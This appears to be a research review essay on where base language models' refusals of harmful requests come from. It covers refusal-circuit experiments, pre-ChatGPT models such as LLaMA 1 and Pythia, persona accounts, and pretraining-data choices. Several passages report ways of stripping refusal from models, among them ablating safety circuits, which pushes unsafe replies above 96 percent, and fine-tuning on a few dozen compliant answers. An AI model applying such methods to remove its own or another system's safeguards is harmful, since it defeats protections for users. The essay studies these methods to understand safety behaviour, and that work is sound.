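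These results partly support Yu and colleagues, since for the harder task the mask relied on something BERT learned in pretraining. They also show that a high score is weak evidence of an ability unless it is compared with the score of a model that lacks that ability. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison for their isolated circuits.

As a control, I would like to see the same search applied to a response that nobody thinks the base model has a mechanism for, such as answering every harmful request with a cake recipe. If a mask of the same size could make the model do that, finding a refusal circuit would show only that the base model can write refusals, which both the amplification and connection accounts accept. Randomising the model's weights would be too easy a control, because the model could no longer write sentences.

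### Removing the circuit from the intact model

The removal experiment is Yu and colleagues' best answer to this objection. If the search had assembled the circuit from parts irrelevant to refusal, the circuit might still refuse on its own, but we would have no reason to expect the intact model's refusals to depend on it. In Llama-3-8B, the model's refusals do depend on the circuit, far more than on an equal number of random neurons.

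General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. After removal, Llama Guard labelled about 90 percent of the replies unsafe, which would be surprising if they were gibberish. Yu, Fu and colleagues warn that a damaged model can instead look safe. One of their masks appeared to eliminate harmful behaviour only because the model had collapsed and scored zero on school mathematics. When they removed a safety circuit from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.7 to 64.2 percent, while the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.8 to 96.9 percent.

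But removing the circuit isn't independent of the search that found it. The search trained the complement, which is the model without the circuit, to give compliant answers to harmful requests. It used 100 such answers, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues needed as few as 50 to make chat models comply, so some of the effect could come from this training rather than from removing the source of refusal. A random mask can't control for this because it hasn't been trained. A mask trained for an unrelated purpose, or only on the refusal term, would be a fairer comparison.

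Setting neurons to zero can also give misleading results, as Yavuz (2026) showed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* using a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B. He selected 12 neurons that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular question.

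The same check would work for refusal. A researcher would set the circuit's neurons to the values they take on a harmless request, instead of zeroing them. In the three-unit example, this changes nothing if the circuit is the apology unit, but cuts refusals of harmful requests to 5 percent if it is the harm unit. Without this check, the removal result shows that the base model's refusals depend on these neurons, but not that the neurons help determine which requests it refuses.

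As a second line of support, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model to refuse by changing only the circuit's neurons, and compared this with fine-tuning an equal number of random neurons. Averaged over four training runs, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 5.5 percent of HarmBench requests after circuit tuning and 20.3 percent after random tuning. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 11.3 and 19.8 percent.

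The advantage in Llama is well supported, since the worst run with the circuit beat the best of 18 runs with random neurons. It shows that fine-tuning these neurons is a good way to teach refusal. That would be true if the neurons already produce refusals, but also if the search had chosen them only because they help to predict refusal text. The Qwen result is also weak evidence about the circuit in the removal experiment, because the researchers fine-tuned a different one, with 3,594 neurons instead of 9,972.

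### Tracking the circuit through fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism, the circuit in the base model should still be recognisable afterwards. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals and extracted a circuit at each of a series of early checkpoints, starting each search from the circuit at the previous one. They measured overlap as the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

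$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between successive circuits was 0.98 at the start of fine-tuning and fell to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with circuits from later checkpoints. But independent searches at a single checkpoint produced circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size share 88 percent of their neurons at an overlap of 0.78 and 41 percent at 0.26.

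The high overlap between checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of continuity. Two searches on the same weights agree less than two searches on different weights when the second starts from the first's result, so part of the apparent stability must come from the starting point. The decline to 0.78 is also hard to interpret, because further training of the mask might change the circuit even if the model stayed the same. Repeating the search from its own result on an unchanged checkpoint would measure this effect, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing so.

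They also don't report removing the base model's circuit from the fine-tuned model, which would be the counterpart of forward transfer and would test amplification more directly than comparing lists of neurons. If the fine-tuned model still refused without the neurons that refusal depends on in its base model, fine-tuning must have created another mechanism for refusal.

### Several circuits in one model

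An overlap of 0.26 is far above chance, since two random sets of this size would overlap by less than 0.01. The searches therefore find some of the same neurons, although Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared part may relate to basic language ability. They interpret the rest as redundancy, meaning that the same model has several circuits that can each produce refusals.

Their removal result fits poorly with redundancy. If a model had several circuits that each produced refusals independently, removing one should leave the others working, but removing a single circuit ended nearly all refusals. The circuits may share a few neurons that every refusal needs. Or they may be like the apology and harm units in the example, which each refuse when isolated but are both needed in the intact model, so removing either one stops most refusals. Finding several circuits that can refuse in isolation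 therefore doesn't mean that the model contains several refusal mechanisms.

Low overlap doesn't establish separate mechanisms either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits in a network can reproduce its behaviour without error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using groups of words that differed in frequency. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports alternative circuits that were not interchangeable.

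An equivalent test for refusal would extract many circuits from one base model, keep only the neurons that most of them share, and check whether this core still refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. If it did, the case for a single mechanism that predates fine-tuning would be much stronger. If the core wrote fluently but didn't refuse harmful requests more often, that would support Yu and colleagues' suggestion about language ability, and the refusals would have to come from neurons that differ between circuits.

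Independent searches may also find such different circuits because base models are often close to evenly split between refusing and complying. Yavuz tested which subsets of 12 neurons could switch a model's answer to a two-step question. When the full set switched the answer, non-overlapping subsets could each do so in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 where the preference was strong. He calls this analysis exploratory. A base model that refuses about half of harmful requests is probably close to evenly split on many of them, so many different sets of neurons could switch its response in either direction. That would also help to explain why removing random neurons from Qwen-2.5-7B stopped so many of its refusals.

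## Refusal in models trained before ChatGPT

Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two base models in which Yu and colleagues found refusal circuits, came out in 2024, so their training data could have included refusals written by chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a model whose training data ends before that date can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies. If such a model still refuses harmful requests, the strictest form of the data account, in which base models refuse only because they imitate modern chatbots, must be wrong.

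### LLaMA 1 and Vicuna

This is why Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B in their study. They say that all the web text in its training data dates from before November 2022. The rest, such as books and code, makes up less than 10 percent of the data and probably contains no ChatGPT-style refusals.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. The researchers give no separate figure for harmless requests, but their three base models refused an average of 3 percent of them, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about 10 percent. It therefore refused harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, even though its training data contained no ChatGPT text.

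LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on it, were long and moralistic. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA 1 on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so the difference is roughly what ChatGPT's text added. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, which Google and Alibaba trained after ChatGPT's release, often refused the way chat models do.

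The researchers compared the styles of the replies by reading them, but the different kinds of refusal could also be labelled and counted. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a labelling scheme, based on linguists' accounts of how people refuse, that separates the words that refuse from those that soften, justify or redirect. It also separates refusals that appeal to ethics from those that appeal to a provider's rules. The second kind would be especially informative in a base model, because people rarely have reason to write "my guidelines don't allow this". If such refusals were common in Gemma 2 and absent from LLaMA 1, chatbot text would be the most likely source.

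The steering results for LLaMA 1 also differ from those for the newer models. Ablation had little effect, and adding the model's own refusal direction often produced incompetent refusals, in which it claimed confusion or inability. Kissane and colleagues suggest that no single direction controls refusal in this model, or that its incompetent refusals have a separate direction, which researchers would have to extract from different prompts.

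The second suggestion fits what Joad and colleagues found in chat models, where removing the safety direction left many refusals unrelated to safety in place. But it doesn't explain why ablating LLaMA 1's own direction didn't remove at least some of the incompetent refusals, since adding that direction can produce them. The model may have several ways of producing "I can't", only one of which uses this direction.

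LLaMA 1 is also weak by later standards, and sometimes it only repeated the instruction. Kissane and colleagues warn that this weakness, or newer training methods, could explain the differences instead of the absence of ChatGPT text. Size alone doesn't explain them, because ablation worked on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters. But a small model trained on better data can be more capable than an older, larger one, so a difference in ability is still a possible explanation.

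### Pythia 12B

Pythia 12B is a cleaner control in one respect, because its training text, the Pile, dates from 2020 and anyone can search it for refusals. With only speaker labels in the prompt, the model often wrote nonsense. Vicuna's opening text, which introduces an "artificial intelligence assistant" that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", raised the model's refusal rate from 13 to 100 percent.

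That jump, which required no change to the weights, is larger than the average gap between the base and chat models in the original study. Pythia can therefore produce refusals far more often than its 13 percent suggests. But the second figure is weak evidence of how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because the comment reporting these results gives no refusal rate for harmless requests. If Pythia also refused most of those when given Vicuna's opening text, the prompt had made it refuse requests in general, not just harmful ones.

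A reader of the post and one of the researchers disagreed about where Pythia could have learned this. The reader looked for such refusals in the Pile, found none, and thought it hard to imagine a person writing the reply the researchers had quoted. The researcher guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online. Both could be right, since a language model can combine ordinary phrases into a reply that appears nowhere in its training data. A systematic count of refusals in the Pile, sorted by what people declined to do, would be better evidence than either comment.

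### Refusals that someone else begins

A third model from this period is Llama-2 7B, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022. Tests of its base version show how much of a refusal a base model can write when given the first words. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). In some runs they also supplied the opening of the reply. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

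| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The remaining 31.4 percent of Llama-2's responses in the first row include partly harmful answers, irrelevant text and nonsense as well as refusals, because only a score of 5 counted as harmful. Kissane and colleagues say that both base models refuse, but their source for this is correspondence with one of the researchers.

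Llama-2 gave a fully harmful reply to more than two thirds of the instructions by default, so it was usually coherent enough to comply. When its reply was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", it almost never complied. Qi and colleagues argue that continuing a refusal's opening without giving help is a natural pattern in language, which a model should already learn in pretraining. Gemma 7B, whose data runs into 2023, behaved much the same, so newer text made little visible difference to whether a model could continue a refusal.

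They also compared the chat models' predictions with the base models' at each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens, which suggests that post-training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies on HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These results support the output part of the connection account. A model can learn how to continue a refusal from text that predates ChatGPT, and post-training makes it much more likely to start one. The results don't show whether the base model's tendency to start a refusal depends on how harmful the request is.

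### When "I can't" doesn't mean "I shouldn't"

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals in training datasets into two basic categories, those where the model is unable to do something and those where it ought not to do it. Searching for stock phrases mixes the two, because either kind can begin with "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The published refusal rates for LLaMA 1 and Pythia don't separate them, so we don't know how many of those models' refusals object to the request.

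A model could give incompetent refusals mostly to harmful requests without recognising harm. The harmful requests in these tests often ask for specialised knowledge, such as how to write malware, while the harmless ones are everyday tasks. Most people who wrote "I don't know how to do that" online were probably responding to something difficult. A base model that learned this pattern would decline a request for malware more often than a request for a dinner recipe, only because writing malware is harder.

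Refusals based on difficulty could also explain why ablation failed in LLaMA 1. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may capture harm well but difficulty poorly, so removing it might leave those refusals in place. Nobody appears to have tested this. A suitable control would pair each harmful request with an equally technical harmless one, such as a question about breaking through a firewall with one about configuring it. If LLaMA 1 declined both equally often, its refusals would reflect difficulty.

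*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, the Hausa study mentioned earlier, shows how a refusal rate can mislead. A judge model labelled each reply to a harmful prompt safe or unsafe, and the paper treats the refusal rate as one minus the rate of successful attacks. Any harmless reply therefore counts as a refusal, even if the model failed to engage with the prompt. The result also provides no evidence about refusal before post-training, because the untuned model that the paper calls a base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model.

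By this measure, the refusal rate was 100 percent for the untuned model and all four fine-tuned versions, so it couldn't reflect the improvement in their language. The share of replies whose language the judge rated medium or high rose from 3.8 percent to 45 percent in the best fine-tuned version.

The study's figures for harmless prompts also call for some caution. It reports that the untuned model refused 9.6 percent of them and had a helpfulness score of 25.6 percent, with half credit for partly helpful replies. If the other 90.4 percent were at least partly helpful, as the paper's three labels imply, the score should be at least 45.2 percent. The 74.4 percent figure for unhelpful replies comes from the same score, so it isn't a reliable count.

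A better measure for English base models would label objections, claims of inability and nonsense separately, in responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It would probably split LLaMA 1's refusal rate of about half into a smaller share of objections and a substantial share of claims of inability.

### The assistant as a character

If pre-ChatGPT models sometimes object to harmful requests, they most likely learned to do so from the people in their training text. Novels, forums and interviews contain many speakers who decline to do things because they can't or because they think it's wrong. A base model predicts what the next speaker would say, so its reply depends on who that speaker seems to be.

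In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that developers can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant just by formatting the prompt as a dialogue, sometimes with example conversations first.

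The idea can be written as an average over possible speakers:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x, t) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, t)\,P(\text{refusal} \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $t$ is the surrounding text and $c$ is the kind of speaker who replies. Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker, a conscientious helper who refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and anyone else, who refuses 5 percent. Both refuse 2 percent of harmless requests. If speaker labels alone make the helper 10 percent likely, the model refuses 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5 percent of harmful requests. If a fuller description makes the helper 90 percent likely, this rises to 81.5 percent, while refusals of harmless requests stay at 2 percent.

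These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a prompt could produce a change like Pythia's without any training. If prompts work this way, describing a conscientious helper should increase refusals of harmful requests and barely affect refusals of harmless ones. Testing this would require Pythia's refusal rate on harmless requests, which is missing.

The words "artificial intelligence" may explain the incompetent refusals, which seem at odds with Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant. In text from before 2020, an AI assistant was often a voice assistant or customer-service bot, both well known for failing to understand people. A model trained on such text might predict an apology and a claim of confusion. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work that found internal features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa were commonly active when a model processed assistant dialogues. That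 work doesn't concern Pythia, so the explanation remains a guess, but replacing "artificial intelligence assistant" with "librarian" would be an easy way to test it.

Testing LLaMA 1 and Pythia can rule out ChatGPT as a source of refusal, but it can't rule out all text by or about automated assistants. Voice assistants had been declining requests for years before ChatGPT's release, and their replies could have entered the Pile through forum posts and software documentation.

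To find the assistant character inside models, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a chat model's average activation when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played many other roles. They then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along this direction and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With stronger steering, more completions described supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and kind, friendly traits. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

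This is direct evidence that base models connect the assistant with human helpers, but only indirect evidence about refusal. Lu and colleagues didn't measure refusals in the base models, and both models came after ChatGPT, so chatbot text could have shaped the connection. In chat models, steering towards the assistant made harmful answers to role-playing prompts much less common but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so a helpful character doesn't necessarily refuse.

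Character and refusal also seem to be separate inside chat models. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the refusal direction in two chat models is nearly perpendicular to the assistant direction, but whether the models express a refusal still depends on how their late layers represent the model's persona. If base models work similarly, the speaker label could affect whether a model refuses a request it recognises as harmful, without changing how strongly it recognises the harm. The link between harm and refusal would then exist before fine-tuning, but only for some characters, and post-training could strengthen it by making one of those characters the default.

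*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the assistant inherits their values. If this applies to refusal, the amplification and connection accounts would each be true of a different part of it. The model would already have learned what a scrupulous person declines, and post-training would attach that behaviour to the assistant and make it more consistent than it was in any single speaker in the training text. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain what assistants do. They also caution that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers overestimate how much post-training reuses existing representations.

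### How much refusal needs no chatbot text

Base models do not refuse only because they have read ChatGPT's refusals, since LLaMA 1 refuses without having read them. With a plain dialogue prompt, a model can decline up to about half of harmful requests without such text, although Pythia's 13 percent suggests that the share can be much lower. These refusals are typically brief, often claim inability and depend heavily on how the prompt describes the speaker. Long, moralising refusals and the single direction that controls them have no clear precedent in these models. Both appear in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, after ChatGPT's release, but with so few models the timing is at most suggestive of ChatGPT's influence.

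*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models that provide a much stricter control, because their training text ends between 1875 and 1930, before there were any chatbots to imitate. The largest, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, has 13 billion parameters, about as many as Pythia 12B, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for any of these models.

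The test would need requests that make sense in 1930, such as how to forge a cheque or obtain poison, matched with harmless requests of similar difficulty. It would also have to use the base version of the model, since instruction-tuned versions may have learned from modern examples. "Assistant" would be a poor speaker label, because in 1930 it suggested someone in a shop or laboratory. The researcher could instead put the same question about poison to a pharmacist and to a criminal's accomplice. If the pharmacist declined and the accomplice answered, the model would have learned from ordinary human text both that the request was harmful and who would object to it.

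## Assistant text, synthetic data and filtering in pretraining corpora

LLaMA 1 learned to refuse without any ChatGPT replies in its training data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose refusals read more like a chat model's, may have had pretraining data that made refusal easier to learn. Both models date from after November 2022, when people began posting ChatGPT conversations on the web, so their data may include some. Developers also add instructions and model-written text to pretraining data, and many filter out unsafe text, which can leave few examples of anyone complying with a harmful request. Google and Alibaba have published enough to show which of these steps they took, but not how each one affected refusal.

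### Chatbot conversations on the web

When a base model continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the training documents that resemble such a dialogue matter most, so a tiny amount of chatbot text can have a large effect. Suppose one page in 100,000 is such a dialogue, and a chatbot wrote the assistant's part in 80 percent of these dialogues. Suppose also that the chatbots refuse 90 percent of harmful requests and the other assistants refuse 10 percent. A model that learns these proportions will refuse 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of harmful requests, although chatbot conversations make up only 0.0008 percent of its training pages.

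At a rate of eight conversations per million pages, a corpus of ten billion pages would contain 80,000 conversations. Nguyen and colleagues changed base models' behavior with only 4,000 safety prompts, but those prompts made up a fifth of their fine-tuning data. A model may learn less from examples scattered through trillions of tokens.

Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of its pages that contain text a language model wrote or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors. The estimated share rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent in August 2026. It was 27.5 percent on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6 percent on the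 best-connected ones, so a model's exposure depends partly on which sites its developer keeps.

Most of this growth came too late to affect the training data of Gemma 2 or Qwen 1.5. Between February 2023 and January 2025, the share grew by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have risen only about six points between early 2023 and mid-2024, when Google released Gemma 2. Corpora that combine many crawls further dilute the newer text with older text. FineWeb, an open corpus from Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Common Crawl publishes roughly nine crawls a year, so no more than about 14 of the 96 could date from after ChatGPT's release.

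The FineWeb team at Hugging Face also looked for chatbot text in its own data, because models trained on the most recent crawls had performed well and it wondered whether text from language models was part of the reason. In *FineWeb*, a blog post about the corpus, the team reports that a proxy for such text rose steeply in recent crawls, but cautions that this simple test can't show that the synthetic text caused the better performance.

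Both measurements cover AI-written text in general, not refusals specifically. An AI-written product description adds as much to the total as a transcript in which ChatGPT declines to write malware, but only the transcript gives a model an example of refusing. It would be more useful to count phrases such as "As an AI language model" in each crawl and check how many are part of a refusal.

There are also anecdotes about base models that sound like assistants. One user gave DeepSeek-V3.1-Base some Python code that appeared to call Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and offer it a wish. The base model wrote a reply in which an "AI language model" said it had no personal wishes. The user had picked this sample from several, and the prompt named a chatbot, so it shows only that the model can imitate one. In *I thought this was a base model*, a post on Hugging Face's website, a user of DeciLM-7B complained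 that the model was really "an assistant model" and kept denying that it could do things. The post includes no prompts or replies, so it's impossible to tell what the model wrote or why.

### Instructions and synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes the pretraining data for successive Qwen models in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

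| Model | Pretraining tokens | Instructions and model-written text | Use of models to assess the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | up to 3 trillion | instruction data | flagging offensive or inappropriate content, among other checks |
| Qwen2 | over 7 trillion for most sizes | multi-task instruction data and text written by Qwen models | removing low-quality text |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | text written by Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical version of it | scoring quality and sorting text by domain |
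| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | trillions of tokens written by Qwen2.5 models, including questions with answers and instructions | labelling over 30 trillion tokens for safety, educational value and other properties |

Qwen 1.5, the version that Kissane and colleagues tested, came between Qwen and Qwen2 and was probably pretrained on instruction data too. Yang and colleagues write that "high-quality multi-task instruction data is integrated into the Qwen2 pre-training process", which they describe as similar to previous Qwen models. They also report that Qwen 1.5's corpus had 3 trillion tokens, the same as the maximum for the original Qwen, so the two models may have shared much of their data.

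Instruction data doesn't necessarily teach refusal, however. Bai and colleagues justify using it by citing studies from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT, in which training on many kinds of task improved performance on new ones. They removed any instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with their test sets, which suggests that some of the data resembled benchmark questions. Such data consists of instructions followed by answers, so training on it might make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The effect on refusal depends on whether the data included harmful requests and how the replies handled them, which neither Bai's group nor Yang's group explains.

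Text written by a chat model could pass on refusal more directly. Yang and colleagues write that Qwen models "are utilized to synthesize high-quality pre-training data". The Qwen Team generated pretraining data for Qwen2.5 with Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a chat model whose post-training included safety data. Behavior that one generation learned in post-training could therefore reach the next generation's base model through pretraining. The same may have happened on a larger scale with Qwen3, although its report doesn't specify whether the Qwen2.5 models that wrote the text were base or chat versions.

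Qwen2.5's synthetic text was mainly about mathematics, code and general knowledge, topics that give a chat model little reason to refuse. The text could still teach a base model to write like an assistant, and the model may then also predict an assistant's refusals if it has seen them elsewhere. A refusal could also enter the corpus by accident if a chat model declined to write a document and the developer kept its reply.

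*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a process that could put refusals into pretraining data. The researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 rewrite informational text as question-and-answer dialogues, and filtered the output only lightly, for example by dropping documents shorter than about 50 tokens. That length filter would have removed a one-sentence refusal to rewrite a page about explosives, but not a paragraph-long one. The same model refused some of the harmful requests in Yu and colleagues' tests, though it would presumably refuse to rewrite a web page much less often. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* doesn't report any refusals in the output.

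Other developers use similar text. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a later Mistral chat model wrote from existing documents. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, one pass through this text would make up about a tenth of the model's 12 trillion pretraining tokens. Tencent included instruction-response pairs in the pretraining data for *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) and used another model to check their quality. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) lists Qwen, GLM-130B and Nemotron-4 as earlier models whose developers tried adding instruction-based or other high-quality data to pretraining.

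### Gemma 2's teacher

Google's description of Gemma 2's pretraining data mentions web documents, code and science articles, but not instructions or model-written text. This may be why the Gemma 2 9B base model couldn't use the chat version's template, while the Qwen 1.5 base model could. But Gemma still produced refusals that read like a chat model's, so a base model can probably learn to refuse this way without developers adding instructions to its pretraining data.

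Gemma 2 9B did learn from another model in a less obvious way. As Google's Gemma Team (2024) explain in *Gemma 2*, they trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation. A small "student" model normally learns to predict the token that actually comes next in a document. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token:

$$L = -\sum_{v} t(v)\,\log s(v)$$

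$t(v)$ and $s(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to $v$ as the next token, given the text so far. Training adjusts the student to minimize $L$, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a document contains a harmful request and a compliant reply that begins with "Here". Ordinary training would raise the probability of "Here". Distillation instead trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.5 to "Here" and 0.4 to "I", as the start of a refusal, the student can learn a tendency to refuse even though the document contains no refusal.

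Distillation can only pass on what the teacher does. The Gemma Team describe one of their experiments as a smaller version of their "target distillation from 27B to 9B", so the teacher for Gemma 2 9B was probably Gemma 2 27B, which they trained from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. They don't say whether the teacher had any post-training. If it was a base model, its refusals must have come from its own pretraining data. If it had been through safety training, the Gemma 2 9B base model could have inherited refusal from that training without being fine-tuned itself.

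Lawrence Chan, commenting on *Base LLMs refuse too*, thought that Google hadn't trained the Gemma 2 base models on synthetic data from larger models. He may be right about the training text, but Google did train the 9B model to match a larger model's next-token probabilities.

### Removing unsafe text

A safety filter could increase refusal without adding a single refusal to the corpus. If $r$ is the share of replies to harmful requests that are refusals before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction $k_r$ of the refusals and $k_c$ of the compliant replies, the share afterwards, $r'$, satisfies

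$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{k_r}{k_c}$$

Suppose a corpus has 20 refusals and 80 compliant replies to harmful requests, and a filter keeps 90 percent of the refusals and 10 percent of the compliant replies. The filtered corpus has 18 refusals and 8 compliant replies, so the refusal share rises from 20 to 69 percent. A model that learned only from these replies would refuse most harmful requests, although it had seen fewer refusals than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

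Filtering can change how common refusal is only if the filter distinguishes refusals from compliant replies. A filter that removes every page about explosives removes both and leaves their ratio unchanged. Even a selective filter can't add refusals to a corpus that has none. Removing the compliant replies from such a corpus leaves the model without examples of how to respond, and it might write something vague or irrelevant. Filtering can therefore explain how common refusal is, but the refusals themselves must come from another source.

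Google clearly filtered Gemma's pretraining data for safety. The Gemma Team write that they "filter the pretraining dataset to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". They call this filtering considerable and say it was meant to make harmful content less likely from both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Google therefore intended the filter to change how the base model behaves. They don't explain how the filter identifies unsafe text or how much it removed, so it's unclear whether the filter would keep a refusal and discard a compliant answer to the same request.

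Other tests cast doubt on whether this filter was enough to produce frequent refusals. The Gemma Team used the same filtering techniques for the original Gemma models, yet in Qi and colleagues' tests the base version of Gemma 7B gave fully harmful replies more often than the base version of Llama-2 7B did. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the base version of Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to most of the StrongREJECT prompts. The filter didn't stop either model from complying, though an unfiltered Gemma might have complied even more often, and these tests used different prompts, templates and scoring rules from Kissane and colleagues'.

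Alibaba's filtering is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues used models that flag offensive or inappropriate content, but only as part of a broader quality score. For Qwen2.5, the team used Qwen2-Instruct models to score the quality of training text. A chat model with safety training might give harmful text low scores even if nobody asked it to assess safety, though the report doesn't discuss this. Qwen3's data has safety labels, which could support a much more precise filter. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team uses the labels to filter and combine data, which could mean anything from discarding unsafe text to adjusting its share.

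Data selection can also remove chatbot conversations. The Qwen2.5 team found that e-commerce, social media and entertainment were overrepresented on the web and often contained repetitive or machine-generated text, so they reduced the share of these domains. People also post chatbot conversations on social media, so Qwen2.5 may have seen fewer scraped refusals than an unfiltered crawl would contain, though *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives no figures for how much of this text remained. At the same time, Qwen2.5 trained on more text from Alibaba's own chat models.

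### Lawrence Chan's argument

Chan used the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 reports to argue that these base models refuse because of their developers' choices about data. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, he wrote that Qwen2's base models are very different from traditional ones such as Pythia. They reliably follow chat templates and score about as well on benchmarks as the fine-tuned versions. He attributed this, and their tendency to refuse, to the data Alibaba had added, and suspected the same was true of Qwen 1.5. For Gemma 2, he guessed that safety filtering mattered more than leaked ChatGPT text.

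The benchmark scores only weakly support the claim about refusal, since better mathematics and code data could raise them without affecting refusal. The ability to follow a chat template is more relevant, because a model that recognises an assistant's turn can use whatever it has learned about assistants.

Another commenter objected that filtering the data and adding some instructions still leaves a model that learned to predict the next word on the internet. Chan replied that he was disputing only the words "on the internet", because developers had added synthetic text and private instruction examples that were never there. This distinction matters for where refusal comes from, because two models can have the same training objective and both count as pretrained, while only one has learned from text produced to train an assistant.

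Chan said in his original comment that he couldn't explain LLaMA 1's refusals. He later withdrew his endorsement of the comment, writing that these refusals "strongly suggest that this is an artefact of training data". He presumably meant that ordinary text can make a base model refuse without special filtering or added instructions. He still found it plausible that filtered and synthetic data, together with ChatGPT text, were a large part of why newer base models follow instructions better and refuse more eloquently.

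This narrower claim fits the results better. LLaMA 1 refused about as many harmful requests as Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 did on average, so the newer data had no obvious effect on how often the models refused. The models differed in how they worded refusals and in whether ablating a single direction stopped them. Newer data could explain both differences, but so could the newer models' greater ability. LLaMA 1's refusals also don't show that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 learned to refuse the same way LLaMA 1 did.

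### Testing the effect of the data

The developers' reports show that these base models could have learned to refuse from assistant text in their training data, or could have been trained on unusually few examples of compliance. But the reports don't compare models trained with and without the relevant text, so they don't show whether the training data affected refusal in either way.

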